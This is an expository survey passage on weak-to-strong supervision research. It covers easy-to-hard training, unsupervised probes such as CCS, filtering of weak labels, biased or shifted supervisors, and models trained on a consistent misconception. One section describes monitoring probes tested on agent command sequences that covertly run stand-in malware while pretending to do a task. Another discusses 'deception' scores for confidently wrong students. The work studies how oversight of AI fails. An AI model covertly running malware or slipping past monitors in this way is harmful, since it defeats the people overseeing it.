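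Burns and colleagues did not know whether supervising superhuman models would be more like training on labels with mistakes or training only on easy questions. Their main experiments left the wrong labels in. In an appendix, they trained only on easy questions, always with correct labels, to separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of mistakes.

### Three measures of difficulty in 2023

The clearest measure came from chess puzzles on the website Lichess. Lichess treats each attempt as a game between the person and the puzzle and gives both an Elo rating, the usual measure of strength in chess, so a puzzle that defeats strong players has a high rating. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on the correct moves for puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300 in steps of 100. They trained each model on 50,000 puzzles, except at the lowest cutoff, where only 25,000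 were available.

These models were fine-tuned on easy puzzles with perfect labels. Across the full range of test puzzles, they beat the same models without fine-tuning, even when they had trained only on puzzles rated 800 or less. The improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, but on puzzles rated above 2000 they did about as well as the untuned models or slightly worse. The untuned models were a strong baseline because their pretraining text included chess games.

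Wrong labels could do more harm than that. In the main chess experiments, some strong students trained by much weaker supervisors were less accurate across the whole test set than the same models without fine-tuning. This is some evidence for dropping unreliable labels, but the two experiments differed in other ways, and Burns and colleagues did not compare them directly.

The language datasets had no difficulty ratings, so Burns and colleagues created them by training models of increasing size on correct answers. A question's difficulty was the size of the smallest model that answered it correctly along with every larger model. If the first, third and fourth of four models were right and the second was wrong, the question's difficulty was the size of the third model. They then trained students on correct labels for questions up to a difficulty cutoff, using the same number of questions for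 each cutoff.

Adding harder questions to the training set generally raised accuracy on the whole test set, so training on easy questions alone was worse than training on a mixture, even when all the labels were correct. For small students, accuracy rose and then fell once the training set included questions too hard for them to fit. Large students trained on easy questions often did well.

For the third measure, GPT-4 picked the easier question from each of many pairs, and Burns and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings. They trained students on correct labels for the easiest 30% or 50% of questions. In these preliminary tests, accuracy rose more steeply with student size than it did when students were trained on a weak model's labels. They warn that the ratings may have been noisy. Noise would put some hard questions among the easy ones, and the students would then seem to generalize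 to hard questions when they had already trained on some.

None of the three measures what people find hard when they supervise an AI system. A question is hard for a small model because the model lacks capacity, but a person may instead lack time, patience or specialist knowledge. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, but the extra context may make them easier for a small model. The chess ratings come from people, but they reflect the whole sequence of moves in a puzzle, while the models had to predict only the first. A puzzle that people find easy can also be hard for a model. So an experimenter who drops the questions that a small model fails is dropping the wrong ones if the aim is to imitate a human supervisor who knows which questions to skip.

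Two studies from 2024 were more encouraging. Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained open models of up to 70 billion parameters on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. They used seven measures of difficulty, six of them based on human judgments such as school grade. Training on easy data usually gave between 70% and 100% of the improvement from training on hard data. Sun, Yu and colleagues, in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained a reward model on the easier problems in MATH and used it to judge solutions to harder ones. Using the reward model to choose the highest-scoring of 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model got 52.5% on a standard test of 500 problems, though that test mixes easy and hard problems.

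### Eliciting answers without labels

A developer who drops the supervisor's labels on hard questions can still use those questions for unsupervised elicitation, a family of methods that draw out what a model already knows without outside labels. Most of these methods look for some property of the model's answers or activations that should distinguish true statements from false ones.

A well-known example is contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which Collin Burns, the first author of the OpenAI study, proposed with other researchers in 2022. Each claim appears twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". The model processes both versions, and a probe reads its activations and gives each version a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no). Training minimises

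[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if one version is true and the other false. The second term is small when one of the probabilities is close to zero, which keeps the probe from answering 50% every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Truth satisfies both conditions, but so do other properties. If the prompt mentions a professor's opinion, a probe that gives 1 to whichever version agrees with the professor and 0 to the other has zero loss, however often the professor is wrong. Training can therefore arrive at any yes-or-no property that reverses when the answer does, and it will probably arrive at the one that stands out most in the activations.

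### Three conditions that earlier tests left out

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that these methods have looked better than they are because they were tested on convenient data. No other feature of the data stood out more than truth, correct and incorrect claims were about equally common, and the model could answer every question. They built datasets that lack each of these properties.

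In this set-up, a developer has unlabelled hard questions, labelled questions that are much easier, and a pretrained model with no further training. The models were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and they had to judge each claim without writing out any reasoning.

| Method | How it scores a claim | Correct labels used |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | Compares the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" | None |
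| Bootstrapped prompt | Does the same after examples that the model labelled itself over several rounds | None |
| CCS probe | Uses the consistency and confidence terms above | None |
| PCA probe | Uses the direction in which the "yes" and "no" activations differ most variably | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Trains on statements that one number is larger than another | Easy questions |
| Supervised probe or prompt (ceiling) | Trains on, or is shown, correct answers to the hard questions | Hard questions |

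Canavan and colleagues gave the unsupervised probes a little help that a developer without correct answers couldn't provide. A probe trained without labels can separate true from false but doesn't identify which side is true, so they picked the side that gave the better score. They also read the activations from the layer where CCS worked best on an unmodified dataset.

#### Features more salient than truth

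The first dataset used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Each problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the model had to say which was better. Canavan and colleagues picked one of the two at random and made it stand out. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer as that solution. In another, that solution had extra punctuation, and in a third it was written in the past or future tense.

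The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. With extra punctuation, most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and with the change of tense, most stayed within 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy most because it was the most salient to the model. They randomly chose which solution the professor favoured, so the opinion was no evidence of which solution was correct.

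Real text contains features like this without anyone adding them. In LIAR, a collection of political statements from a fact-checking website, each statement has one label for accuracy and another for political leaning. Every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels when the prompt asked about political leaning, and almost every method's answers still did when it asked about factual accuracy. Similarly, for online comments, nearly all the methods' answers tracked whether a comment was toxic at least as closely as whether it was sexually explicit, even when the prompt asked about explicitness.

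Human supervision can be poor on hard questions, which is a reason to replace human labels. But a method that uses no labels may measure something else, and the wording of the question does little to prevent this.

#### Mostly correct or mostly safe examples

A developer looking for rare failures has mostly good examples to train on. Canavan and colleagues imitated this by varying the share of correct solutions in the maths training set from 0% to 100%. CCS and PCA probes did much worse when every training solution was correct. This was expected, because before training these probes, the developer subtracts the average "yes" activation from every "yes" version and the average "no" activation from every "no" version. If every solution is correct, every "yes" is true and every "no" is false, so the subtraction should also remove most of the information about truth. The same should happen if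 every solution is incorrect, but probes trained on only incorrect solutions did as well as those trained on a balanced set, or better, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising.

The other test of imbalance used sequences of ten commands that an AI agent had run on a computer. In the malicious sequences, the agent downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware while pretending to do a task. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of the training set. The score was AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

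With 99% or 100% safe training data, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model. It was trained only on comparisons of numbers, not on the commands, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored only 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS reached with balanced data.

In a shorter account of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues attribute the low scores on balanced data partly to salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths overall, so a probe that picked up on length would not have learned to tell them apart. The dataset is also flawed because a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

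#### Questions the model can't answer

A good method should give an uncertain score to hard questions whose answers the model could not know. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed the maths solutions with political claims that are matters of opinion, such as those about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A method should score correct solutions very high, incorrect ones very low, and the political claims in between.

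They measured this with a ratio:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

Var(G) and Var(P) are the variances of the scores on maths and politics, and μ_G and μ_P are the average scores. The ratio is close to 1 if the maths scores are spread out and the politics scores cluster around the maths average. It is 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

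Some methods separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but none of those without correct labels on the hard questions reached a relative confidence of 0.6. If the maths and political scores have the same average, a relative confidence of 0.6 means that the political scores still have two-thirds the variance of the maths scores. The bootstrapped prompt was good at maths but ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. CCS instead learned to tell maths from politics. This creates a gap between the average scores for the two subjects, which also lowers relative confidence, so a low value doesn't always mean that a method was overconfident about opinions. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing two such different kinds of question is unrealistic.

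### Two partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways of making these methods more robust. The first combined unsupervised and easy-to-hard training in one probe, by adding the CCS loss on the hard questions to a supervised loss on the easy ones. The unlabelled hard questions would show which properties are salient in the hard task, and the easy labels would rule out those unrelated to truth.

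The second remedy was to use many probes instead of one, in the hope that at least some would track truth even if truth was not the most salient property. They took 128 or 256 random probes, or the same number of PCA directions, and combined the scores. In one version, each probe had a weight of 1 if it agreed with the ensemble so far on more than half the training examples and −1 if it did not. In another, the weight depended on how well the probe did on the easy labelled questions, so this version combined both remedies. A probe with an AUROC of 0.8 on those questions counted about 20 times as much as one at 0.5.

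These methods sometimes beat the others, but not reliably. The ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that followed factual accuracy more than political leaning on the LIAR statements, yet they failed on the online comments. If most probes track the professor's opinion, weighting them by agreement favours the probes that track it. Rescaling the probes to have the same spread of scores made an ensemble worse in a test with the professor's opinion. A method from earlier work, which sorts the activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, made no appreciable difference.

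The tests did not include any fine-tuning or weak-to-strong method, so a student trained on a weak supervisor's labels might do better under the same conditions. Canavan and colleagues note that the confidence losses in weak-to-strong training resemble the unsupervised methods they tested. They worry most that a developer would not notice a failure. Unsupervised elicitation is most useful where no correct answers exist, and there the scores from a probe that has found the wrong property look just like a good probe's.

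### Choosing which weak labels to trust

On hard questions, a developer could keep the labels that are probably right instead of dropping them all. The simplest sign that a label is right is the supervisor's confidence. Burns and colleagues trained students only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the weak model was most confident about. This helped when the weak labels were very bad, around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once they were 70% to 80% accurate. Confidence was a fair guide because the weak models were well calibrated, meaning that their confident answers were right more often than their hesitant ones. A supervisor that chooses tempting wrong answers is not well calibrated on the questions that have them, so the filter would keep its confident mistakes and throw out its hesitant but correct answers.

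The trust functions of Uzunoğlu and colleagues assess each label using the weak teacher's internal activations instead, partly because models often give fluent wrong answers with high confidence. For competition mathematics, they trained the function on MATH problems with known answers and applied it to Omni-MATH, a harder collection. Their breakdown by difficulty, for a teacher with 1.7 billion parameters, gives a rough idea of how well the function works on hard questions. They used an automatic check to determine which of the labels the function kept were right.

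| Difficulty | Questions available | Labels kept | Kept labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 335 | 239 | 76% |
| 2 to 3 | 343 | 106 | 61% |
| 3 to 4 | 224 | 20 | 65% |
| 4 to 5 | 957 | 37 | 16% |
| 5 to 6 | 890 | 14 | 21% |

The function kept 71% of the labels in the easiest group and about 3% of those in the two hardest. That protected the student from most of the teacher's errors on hard questions. But about four in five of the 51 hard labels it kept were wrong. On those questions, the teacher's activations must have looked the way they do when it is right, so a high trust score was almost no evidence that a label was correct. In practice, the function mostly selected easy questions for training.

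The trust function did more than pick easy questions. On chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues also drew unfiltered weak labels with the same spread of puzzle ratings as the trusted ones. A student with 1.7 billion parameters scored 24.8% with these labels, close to the 25.4% it scored with the trust function and above the 22.1% it scored with weak labels drawn at random. A student with 14 billion parameters scored 35.9%, below both the 38.1% from random weak labels and the 44.1% from the trust function. Larger students apparently gained from correct labels rather than from easy puzzles.

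Models trained on filtered labels did almost as well on maths as models trained on correct ones. With filtered labels, a 4-billion-parameter student went from 10.9% to 22.0% on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 22.9% with correct labels. Unfiltered labels brought it to 19.6%, but that gain may have had little to do with the labels, since earlier work had found that Qwen models can improve in this kind of training even when the rewards are meaningless. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a Gemma teacher and a Llama student. The student scored 45.8% before training, 43.0% after training with unfiltered labels, 51.1% with filtered labels and 51.7% with correct labels.

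These findings are limited evidence about a teacher that is confidently wrong in ways missing from the function's training data. The function learns what errors look like from questions with known answers, so it can recognise a tempting mistake only if similar ones occur there. A function trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions had an AUROC of 0.56, close to guessing. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also describe how to set the trust threshold to limit the share of kept labels that are wrong, but this requires correct answers to a sample of the target questions. They list noisy human labels as still to be tested.

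In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) skipped the weak label when the strong student model was likely to answer correctly itself. To predict this, they trained a classifier on top of the student using ARC, a set of school science questions with known answers. If the predicted probability was above 0.8, the student trained on its own answer. Otherwise, it trained on the weak label, slightly adjusted towards the labels of similar questions.

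With GPT-2 supervising a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method raised PGR over ordinary fine-tuning from 0.46 to 0.65 on science questions, from 0.04 to 0.15 on yes-or-no reading questions, and from 0.21 to 0.35 on commonsense reading questions. It also beat the confidence loss on all three, including the yes-or-no questions, where the confidence loss had left the student worse than its supervisor. With a stronger, 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor, the method reached PGRs of 0.71, 0.41 and 0.45, again beating both ordinary fine-tuning and the confidence loss on each. With that supervisor, removing the classifier hurt performance more than removing the adjustment of the weak labels.

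This method can catch a confidently wrong supervisor only when the student knows the answer and the classifier recognises this, because the supervisor's label is then left out of training. On questions the student doesn't know, the weak label stays, and the adjustment can barely change it. The new label is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times a weighted average of nearby labels, so a label that gives the right answer a probability of 0.05 can rise to 0.145 at most. Only labels that started between about 0.44 and 0.56 can switch to the other answer.

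The classifier is also least reliable on hard questions. Lang and colleagues report that it generalizes across tasks and difficulties. After training on ARC, it had an AUROC of 0.89 on the science questions and about 0.8 on both kinds of reading question, but only 0.64 on Winogrande, a harder test of common sense, and 0.48 on the GSM8K maths problems, which is no better than chance. Training on GSM8K itself raised its score there only to 0.69. Lang and colleagues didn't run the full method on either of the harder tasks. On problems like GSM8K, the classifier's choice between the student's answer and the supervisor's would be close to arbitrary, and whenever it wrongly judged that the student knew the answer, the student would train on its own mistake.

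## Supervisors misled by an irrelevant cue

A classifier can learn to tell cows from camels by the ground they stand on. Most photographed cows stand on grass and most photographed camels on sand, so "grass means cow" is usually right, but it fails on a camel in a meadow. The background is a spurious cue because it correlates with the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it.

People pick up such cues in much the same way. Long answers are often more thorough than short ones, and people who sound confident often know the subject, so a busy judge who goes by length or tone will usually be right. A doctor who has mostly seen a disease in one group of patients may miss it in another that doesn't fit the stereotype. In both examples, the mistakes fall on the minority of cases where the cue is misleading. Burns and colleagues tied the error to length by hand when they mislabelled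 the longest prompts, but a supervisor can also learn such an error from skewed experience, as a person would.

### Two places where the bias can enter

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, controlled how often the cue misleads in both the labelled data that trains the weak teacher and the unlabelled data that the teacher then labels for the student. They call the examples with a misleading cue the "minority".

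One of their datasets, Waterbirds, contains pictures of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land backgrounds. Its skewed training set has 1,057 waterbirds on water and 3,498 landbirds on land, but only 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water, so the minority share is 5%. In a balanced set the four combinations are equally common, so the minority share is 50%.

A teacher trained on the skewed set will tend to label a duck in a field as a landbird. But a student can pick up the cue even from a teacher that makes no such mistakes. If 95% of the student's pictures have the usual background, the rule "water means waterbird, land means landbird" gives the correct label for 95% of them.

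### A formula for the student's error

Liu and colleagues analyse a regression problem, in which the models predict a number instead of a category. Each example has core features, which determine the right number, and cue features, which show whether the example is typical. The teacher fits a linear model to a small set of noisy ground-truth labels, and the student fits another to the teacher's predictions on a larger set. Both models can represent the core features fully, but the teacher's representation mixes them with more cue features than the student's, so the teacher needs more data to learn the same thing.

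When both sets are large compared with the number of core features, the errors are:

teacher's error = σ²γ · [p + ‖(t − ℓ) μ_T‖² / s²]

student's error = σ²γ · [p′ + ‖(u − ℓ) μ_T + (t − u) Ξ μ_S‖² / s²] + a remainder

The symbols have these meanings:

- ℓ, u and t are the minority shares in the teacher's labelled data, the student's unlabelled data and the test data;
- σ² is the variance of the noise in the teacher's training labels, and γ is the number of core features per labelled example;
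- p is one more than the number of cue features the teacher uses;
- μ_T and μ_S are the gaps between typical and minority examples in the teacher's and the student's cue features, and s² is the variance of each cue feature within a group;
- Ξ is a matrix that measures how far the two models represent the cue alike, with every entry zero if their representations have nothing in common;
- p′ is 1 plus the sum of the squared entries of Ξ, and it is never larger than p.

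The remainder shrinks towards zero as the student gets more unlabelled examples. If Ξ is also zero, the student's error becomes σ²γ · [1 + (u − ℓ)² D], where D = ‖μ_T‖²/s² measures how sharply the teacher separates the two groups. The student can't reproduce how the teacher's mistakes vary with the cue, so it learns their average over its own examples. That average is smallest when the student's mix of examples matches the mix that trained the teacher.

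With enough unlabelled data, the student therefore does at least as well as its teacher whenever u = ℓ, and it gains most when the two models represent the cue differently. As u and ℓ move apart, the gain shrinks with the square of the difference, and the student can end up doing worse than its teacher.

Suppose p is 3, D is 50, and the minority makes up 40% of the teacher's data and half of the test data. In units of σ²γ, the teacher's error is 3 + 0.1² × 50 = 3.5. The student's error is 1 if the minority is also 40% of its unlabelled data, but 1 + 0.3² × 50 = 5.5 if the minority is only 10%. With the 10% share, the student does worse than its teacher whenever D is above 12.5 × (p − 1), which is 25 here. If D were 10, the student's error would be 1.9 and the teacher's 3.1.

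The formula can't describe two distinct groups, though. For a teacher trained on a balanced set, the cue term is zero on a balanced test but D/4 on typical examples alone and D/4 on minority examples alone. With two distinct groups, the error on a balanced test would have to be the average of the errors on its two halves. The formula instead describes a single population whose average cue shifts with the minority share. With two distinct groups and a student that doesn't register the cue at all, the same calculation puts the teacher's error at about 3.1 and the student's at about 1.3 in the example above. The student does better than the teacher even though the mismatch still adds to its error.

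The regression also leaves out what makes a cue tempting, because its cue features are unrelated to the right answer. The teacher is wrong more often on unfamiliar examples because it has seen too few of them, and with unlimited labelled data it would make no mistakes. Its errors reflect inexperience more than prejudice, so the case for the effect rests mainly on the experiments, where the cue does correlate with the answer.

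### Experiments with misleading images

Liu and colleagues used four image datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Minority share in the skewed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 5% |
| BFFHQ | Young or old face | Gender | 0.5% |
| BG-COCO | Cat or dog | Indoor or outdoor scene | 5% |
| ImageNet-9 | Nine kinds of object | Background typical of the kind | 0% |

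The teachers and students came from five pretrained vision models, which gave up to ten pairs. Liu and colleagues froze the models and trained only a final classification layer. They tested on balanced sets and measured average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which is a model's lowest accuracy on any combination of answer and cue. ImageNet-9 has no clear groups, so they measured only average accuracy on it.

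When the teacher had trained on balanced data, the student improved as its own data became more balanced. Average accuracy rose in 36 of the 40 combinations of dataset and model pair, and worst-group accuracy rose in 29 of 30.

When the teacher and student had trained on equally skewed data, the student beat the teacher on average on all four datasets. Making the student's data more balanced usually made the student worse, lowering average accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations and worst-group accuracy in 22 of 30. The teacher and test set stayed the same in each comparison, so the student itself had become less accurate.

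The majority rule suggests why. A teacher that labels pictures by their background mislabels many minority pictures, and the more of these the student trains on, the more evidence it has that a waterbird on land is a landbird. A student that sees few of them can fall back on its pretraining. In these experiments, having a biased teacher label a wider variety of cases mostly gave the student more of the teacher's mistakes to learn from.

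### Retraining on the student's confident examples

Liu and colleagues' remedy adds a second round of training:

1. Train the student on all the teacher's labels as usual.
2. Rank the examples by how confident the student is about each, and keep a fixed share from the top, between 20% and 100%.
3. Retrain the student on the teacher's labels for those examples, with a loss that tolerates wrong labels.

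The loss is (1 − P^q)/q, where P is the probability the student gives the teacher's label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy, which grows without limit as P approaches 0. If the student gives the teacher's label a probability of 1%, cross-entropy is 4.6, but the tolerant loss with q at 0.7 is 1.4 and cannot exceed 1.43. A wrong label that contradicts a confident student therefore has less influence on training.

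The remedy raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 cases. The table shows the mean improvement over ordinary weak-to-strong training as a percentage of the original accuracy, so a 10% improvement would raise a student's accuracy from 70% to 77%.

| Dataset | Balanced teacher, skewed student data: average | Worst group | Skewed teacher, balanced student data: average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
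| Waterbirds | 6.3% | 10.1% | 7.7% | 32.2% |
| BFFHQ | 5.5% | 4.1% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| BG-COCO | 10.5% | 11.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | 12.2% | – | 11.2% | – |

On Waterbirds, the remedy also beat the confidence loss, by between 3 and 6 points of relative improvement on each measure.

With a skewed teacher, most of the benefit came from choosing which examples the student trained on. On Waterbirds, training on all of them lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points, while going back to cross-entropy lowered it by 2.4. The filter keeps the examples the student is most confident about. Almost all of these were typical pictures, in which the background matches the bird, and the teacher had labelled nearly all of them correctly. So the filter works by discarding the hard pictures, where the cue misleads, and the student has to classify a waterbird on land using what it learned from other pictures.

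The method needs no labels for which examples are in the minority, but it needs some knowledge of the bias. For skewed teachers, Liu and colleagues limited the filter to keeping at most 60% of the examples, because they knew that discarding minority examples would help. They also tuned the settings separately in each case. Someone overseeing a more capable system might not know which cue is misleading the judges, or whether the skew is in the judges' experience or in the cases they are judging.

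The filter also assumes that the student is confident mainly where the labels are right. This was true in Waterbirds because the student could recognise birds before training. A student that has already learned the cue may be most confident where the cue is strongest, including where the cue is wrong.

### Supervisors labelling unfamiliar data

A supervisor can also make mistakes because the cases are unfamiliar. A radiologist used to one machine may misread scans from another. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, imitated this by training a weak model on one kind of data and having it label a different kind. They chose the change in data but did not design the errors the weak model made.

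In their first test, AlexNet labelled photographs for a student, a classifier on top of a stronger vision model. On ordinary photographs the PGR was 0.74. They then tried 19 kinds of damage to the photographs, such as blur, fog and digital noise. Averaged over two versions of the test, the student did worse than AlexNet on 11 of the 19. In one version, with a frosted-glass blur, AlexNet got 9.6%, the student 7.8% and the ceiling model 31.8%.

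The damage made AlexNet's errors more common as well as different. Heavy noise cut its accuracy from 56% to about 5%, which left the student almost nothing to learn from. The student kept a large gain only under mild changes, such as altered brightness, where AlexNet was still right more than 40% of the time. This test did not hold the error rate fixed, as Burns and colleagues' label sets did, so it can't show how much of the loss came from the pattern of errors.

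Natural shifts in the data had a similar effect. Jeon and colleagues used images from wildlife cameras in new places, tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from a different period. The average PGR was only 0.02. On the satellite images, the student scored 25.7%, its teacher 26.2% and the ceiling model 59.7%.

The change of data seemed to matter much less for preferences between chat responses, which are closer to how people supervise AI systems now. When a weak model trained on helpfulness preferences labelled harmlessness preferences, the PGR was 0.22, compared with 0.23 when the weak model had trained on harmlessness preferences. However, the student had three times as much data in the first case, which may have hidden some of the damage.

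Jeon and colleagues' remedy is to use several weak models and learn how much weight to give each. The student trains first on the examples where all the weak models agree. Training then alternates between updating the student and updating the weights, with more weight going to weak models whose labels match the student's predictions. With three weak models, this raised the average PGR on the natural image shifts to 0.16, compared with 0.10 with equal weights. The student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate weak model, although it had no access to correct answers.

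Most of the gap to the ceiling remained. Jeon and colleagues' explanation for the weighting also assumes that the weak models' combined answer usually matches the best weak model's. That is plausible in their main tests, where the weak models differed only in their random starting values. The remedy still beat the alternatives when the weak models had different designs or training data, with a PGR of about 0.10. But if all the supervisors rely on the same cue, they will agree on examples they all get wrong, and the student will start its training on those. As Li and Cai found, comparing the supervisors with one another wouldn't reveal these shared errors.

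### Confident mistakes where the teacher is unsure

Liu and colleagues' filter and the confidence loss both rely on the student's confidence, as does a reviewer who accepts an AI system's answer because the system seems sure. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, measured how often a student is confidently wrong on questions where its teacher is unsure. They did not deliberately introduce any errors.

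The teacher was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the student was one with 8 billion. Two datasets supplied pairs of chat responses with human preferences about which was safer or less harmful. From each, Osooli and colleagues took 5,000 pairs to train the teacher, 5,000 for the teacher to relabel and 5,000 for the final test. They trained the teacher either by supervised fine-tuning on the responses people preferred or by RLHF. They then trained the student on the teacher's preferences, either by fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning, which made four combinations for each dataset.

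A model's confidence in a pair ranged from 0 to 1 and was calculated from how much higher the model's probability was for the response people preferred than for the one they rejected. A confidence above 0.5 meant the model agreed with people. The blind-spot score was the share of the student's errors on which the student's confidence was below 0.25 and the teacher's was between 0.25 and 0.75. Osooli and colleagues call this deception, but the score measures misplaced confidence and is not evidence of intent.

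Scores ranged from 0.002 to 0.457. The highest was on PKU-SafeRLHF, when both the teacher and the student were trained by reinforcement learning. The other three combinations of training methods on that dataset scored below 0.02. On the other dataset, HH-RLHF, the highest score was 0.162, for a fine-tuned teacher and a student trained by reinforcement learning. So the results of training the student by reinforcement learning depended on the teacher and the data.

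A broader score also counts cases where the teacher was confidently wrong, which helps to separate errors the student may have inherited from errors of its own. With reinforcement learning for both models, the broad score on HH-RLHF was 0.300 and the blind-spot score was 0.073, so the teacher was confidently wrong in about three-quarters of these cases. On PKU-SafeRLHF the scores were 0.486 and 0.457, so the teacher was unsure in nearly all of them. A developer who checked only for the supervisor's known biases would miss errors like these.

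Of the quantities Osooli and colleagues compared, the variance of the student's confidence was the best warning sign, with a rank correlation of 0.93 with the blind-spot score. They tested only eight settings and describe the result as exploratory. Some of the correlation is probably built into the measure, because a student whose confidence stays close to 0.5 can't be confidently wrong.

The students also preferred the wrong response in 47% to 56% of the test pairs, about what guessing would give. Either they learned very little about these preferences, or the probability of a response's words is a poor measure of what they learned. In either case, the scores are weak evidence about how a student that had learned the task well would behave in its teacher's blind spots.

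## Models trained on a consistent misconception

A pupil who expands brackets by multiplying only the first term will turn 2(x + 4) = 14 into 2x + 4 = 14 and get x = 5 instead of 3. The subtraction and division that follow are correct. The pupil will make the same mistake on the next equation with a bracket, and will solve equations without brackets correctly.

A supervisor with a consistent misconception gives wrong answers that agree with one another. As with other predictable errors, a student trained on enough of the supervisor's labels learns to make the same mistake.

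A model can learn to give the wrong answer without losing the right one. A teacher who knows algebra can predict a pupil's mistakes, and a strong model that learned algebra in pretraining may likewise represent both the mistaken solution and the correct one. Its answers would be no better than its supervisor's, so its PGR would be 0, but an overseer with access to its activations might be able to read off the correct solution.

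### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 12 sets of two-choice questions, each with correct labels and a second set of labels that follow a wrong rule. They trained models to give the correct label when "Alice" appears in the prompt and the wrong rule's label when "Bob" appears.

In the addition set, Bob accepts a sum only if it is the true sum with its first digit raised by one. The true sum of 273 and 418 is 691. If the prompt gives 691, Alice labels it "true" and Bob labels it "false". If it gives 791, the labels are reversed, and if it gives 681, both label it "false".

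In the capitals dataset, Bob assumes that a region's most populous city is its capital. When the question is whether Los Angeles is the capital of California, Bob's label is "yes" and Alice's is "no". They agree on Boston and Massachusetts because Boston is both the state's largest city and its capital.

People make the second mistake, but hardly anyone makes the first. Some of the other rules are closer to spurious cues. For example, Bob labels a product review positive if it contains any of about 2,000 positive words.

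Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight pretrained models separately on each dataset, producing 96 "quirky" models. The pretrained models had between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. They used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the model's weights.

This differs from weak-to-strong training because no weaker model supplies the labels, and the name in the prompt indicates which kind of label applies. Weak-to-strong researchers hope that the student won't pick up its supervisor's errors, whereas Mallen and colleagues deliberately trained the errors in. Their study therefore shows what may remain inside a model that has acquired a misconception, but not how readily a student acquires one.

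### Reading the truth from Bob's prompts

Each of their probes reads the activations of a single layer. In the main test, they trained the probes on Alice's prompts with the easiest quarter of the questions and tested them on Bob's prompts with the hardest quarter. Harder questions had, for instance, larger numbers in the arithmetic sets and less populous cities in the geography sets. The easy questions represent those that people can check and the model answers truthfully, while the hard ones represent those that nobody can check and on which the model may be wrong.

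On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the model's output, so a probe could learn to detect either one. Only Bob's prompts, where the two differ, show which it learned. On these, probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while some on later layers predicted the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe had at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing, measured on prompts like those it was trained on. If the best layer scored 0.90 and guessing scored 0.50, they would take the first layer to reach 0.88.

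These scores are AUROCs, which here give the chance that a probe rates a random true statement above a random false one. A probe that ranks every pair backwards scores 0.

Mallen and colleagues report how much of a gap in AUROC each probe recovered:

recovery = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. Both probes use the final layer. The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs, which uses the same paired versions of each question as CCS but trains on labels. It recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling when the training and test questions were equally hard. When trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

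The paper calls this quantity PGR, but PGR in weak-to-strong experiments compares models' answers. Here, all three terms describe probes, and the model's own answers to Bob's prompts are as wrong as before. A recovery of 75% means someone reading the activations could do much better than someone reading the answers.

The figure is also hard to interpret when the floor is very low or close to the ceiling. On the squaring questions, the floor was 0.26, because Bob's answers there tend to be the opposite of the truth, and the ceiling was 0.82. A probe that guessed at random would have recovered 43% of that gap. On the capitals, where the wrong rule is most like a human misconception, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, because the models had trouble learning Bob's labels. With so small a gap, the best method's recovery was −1.03. Averaging the AUROCs across datasets before taking the ratio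 reduces the distortion, but the capitals provide almost no evidence about whether models trained on a misconception still represent the truth.

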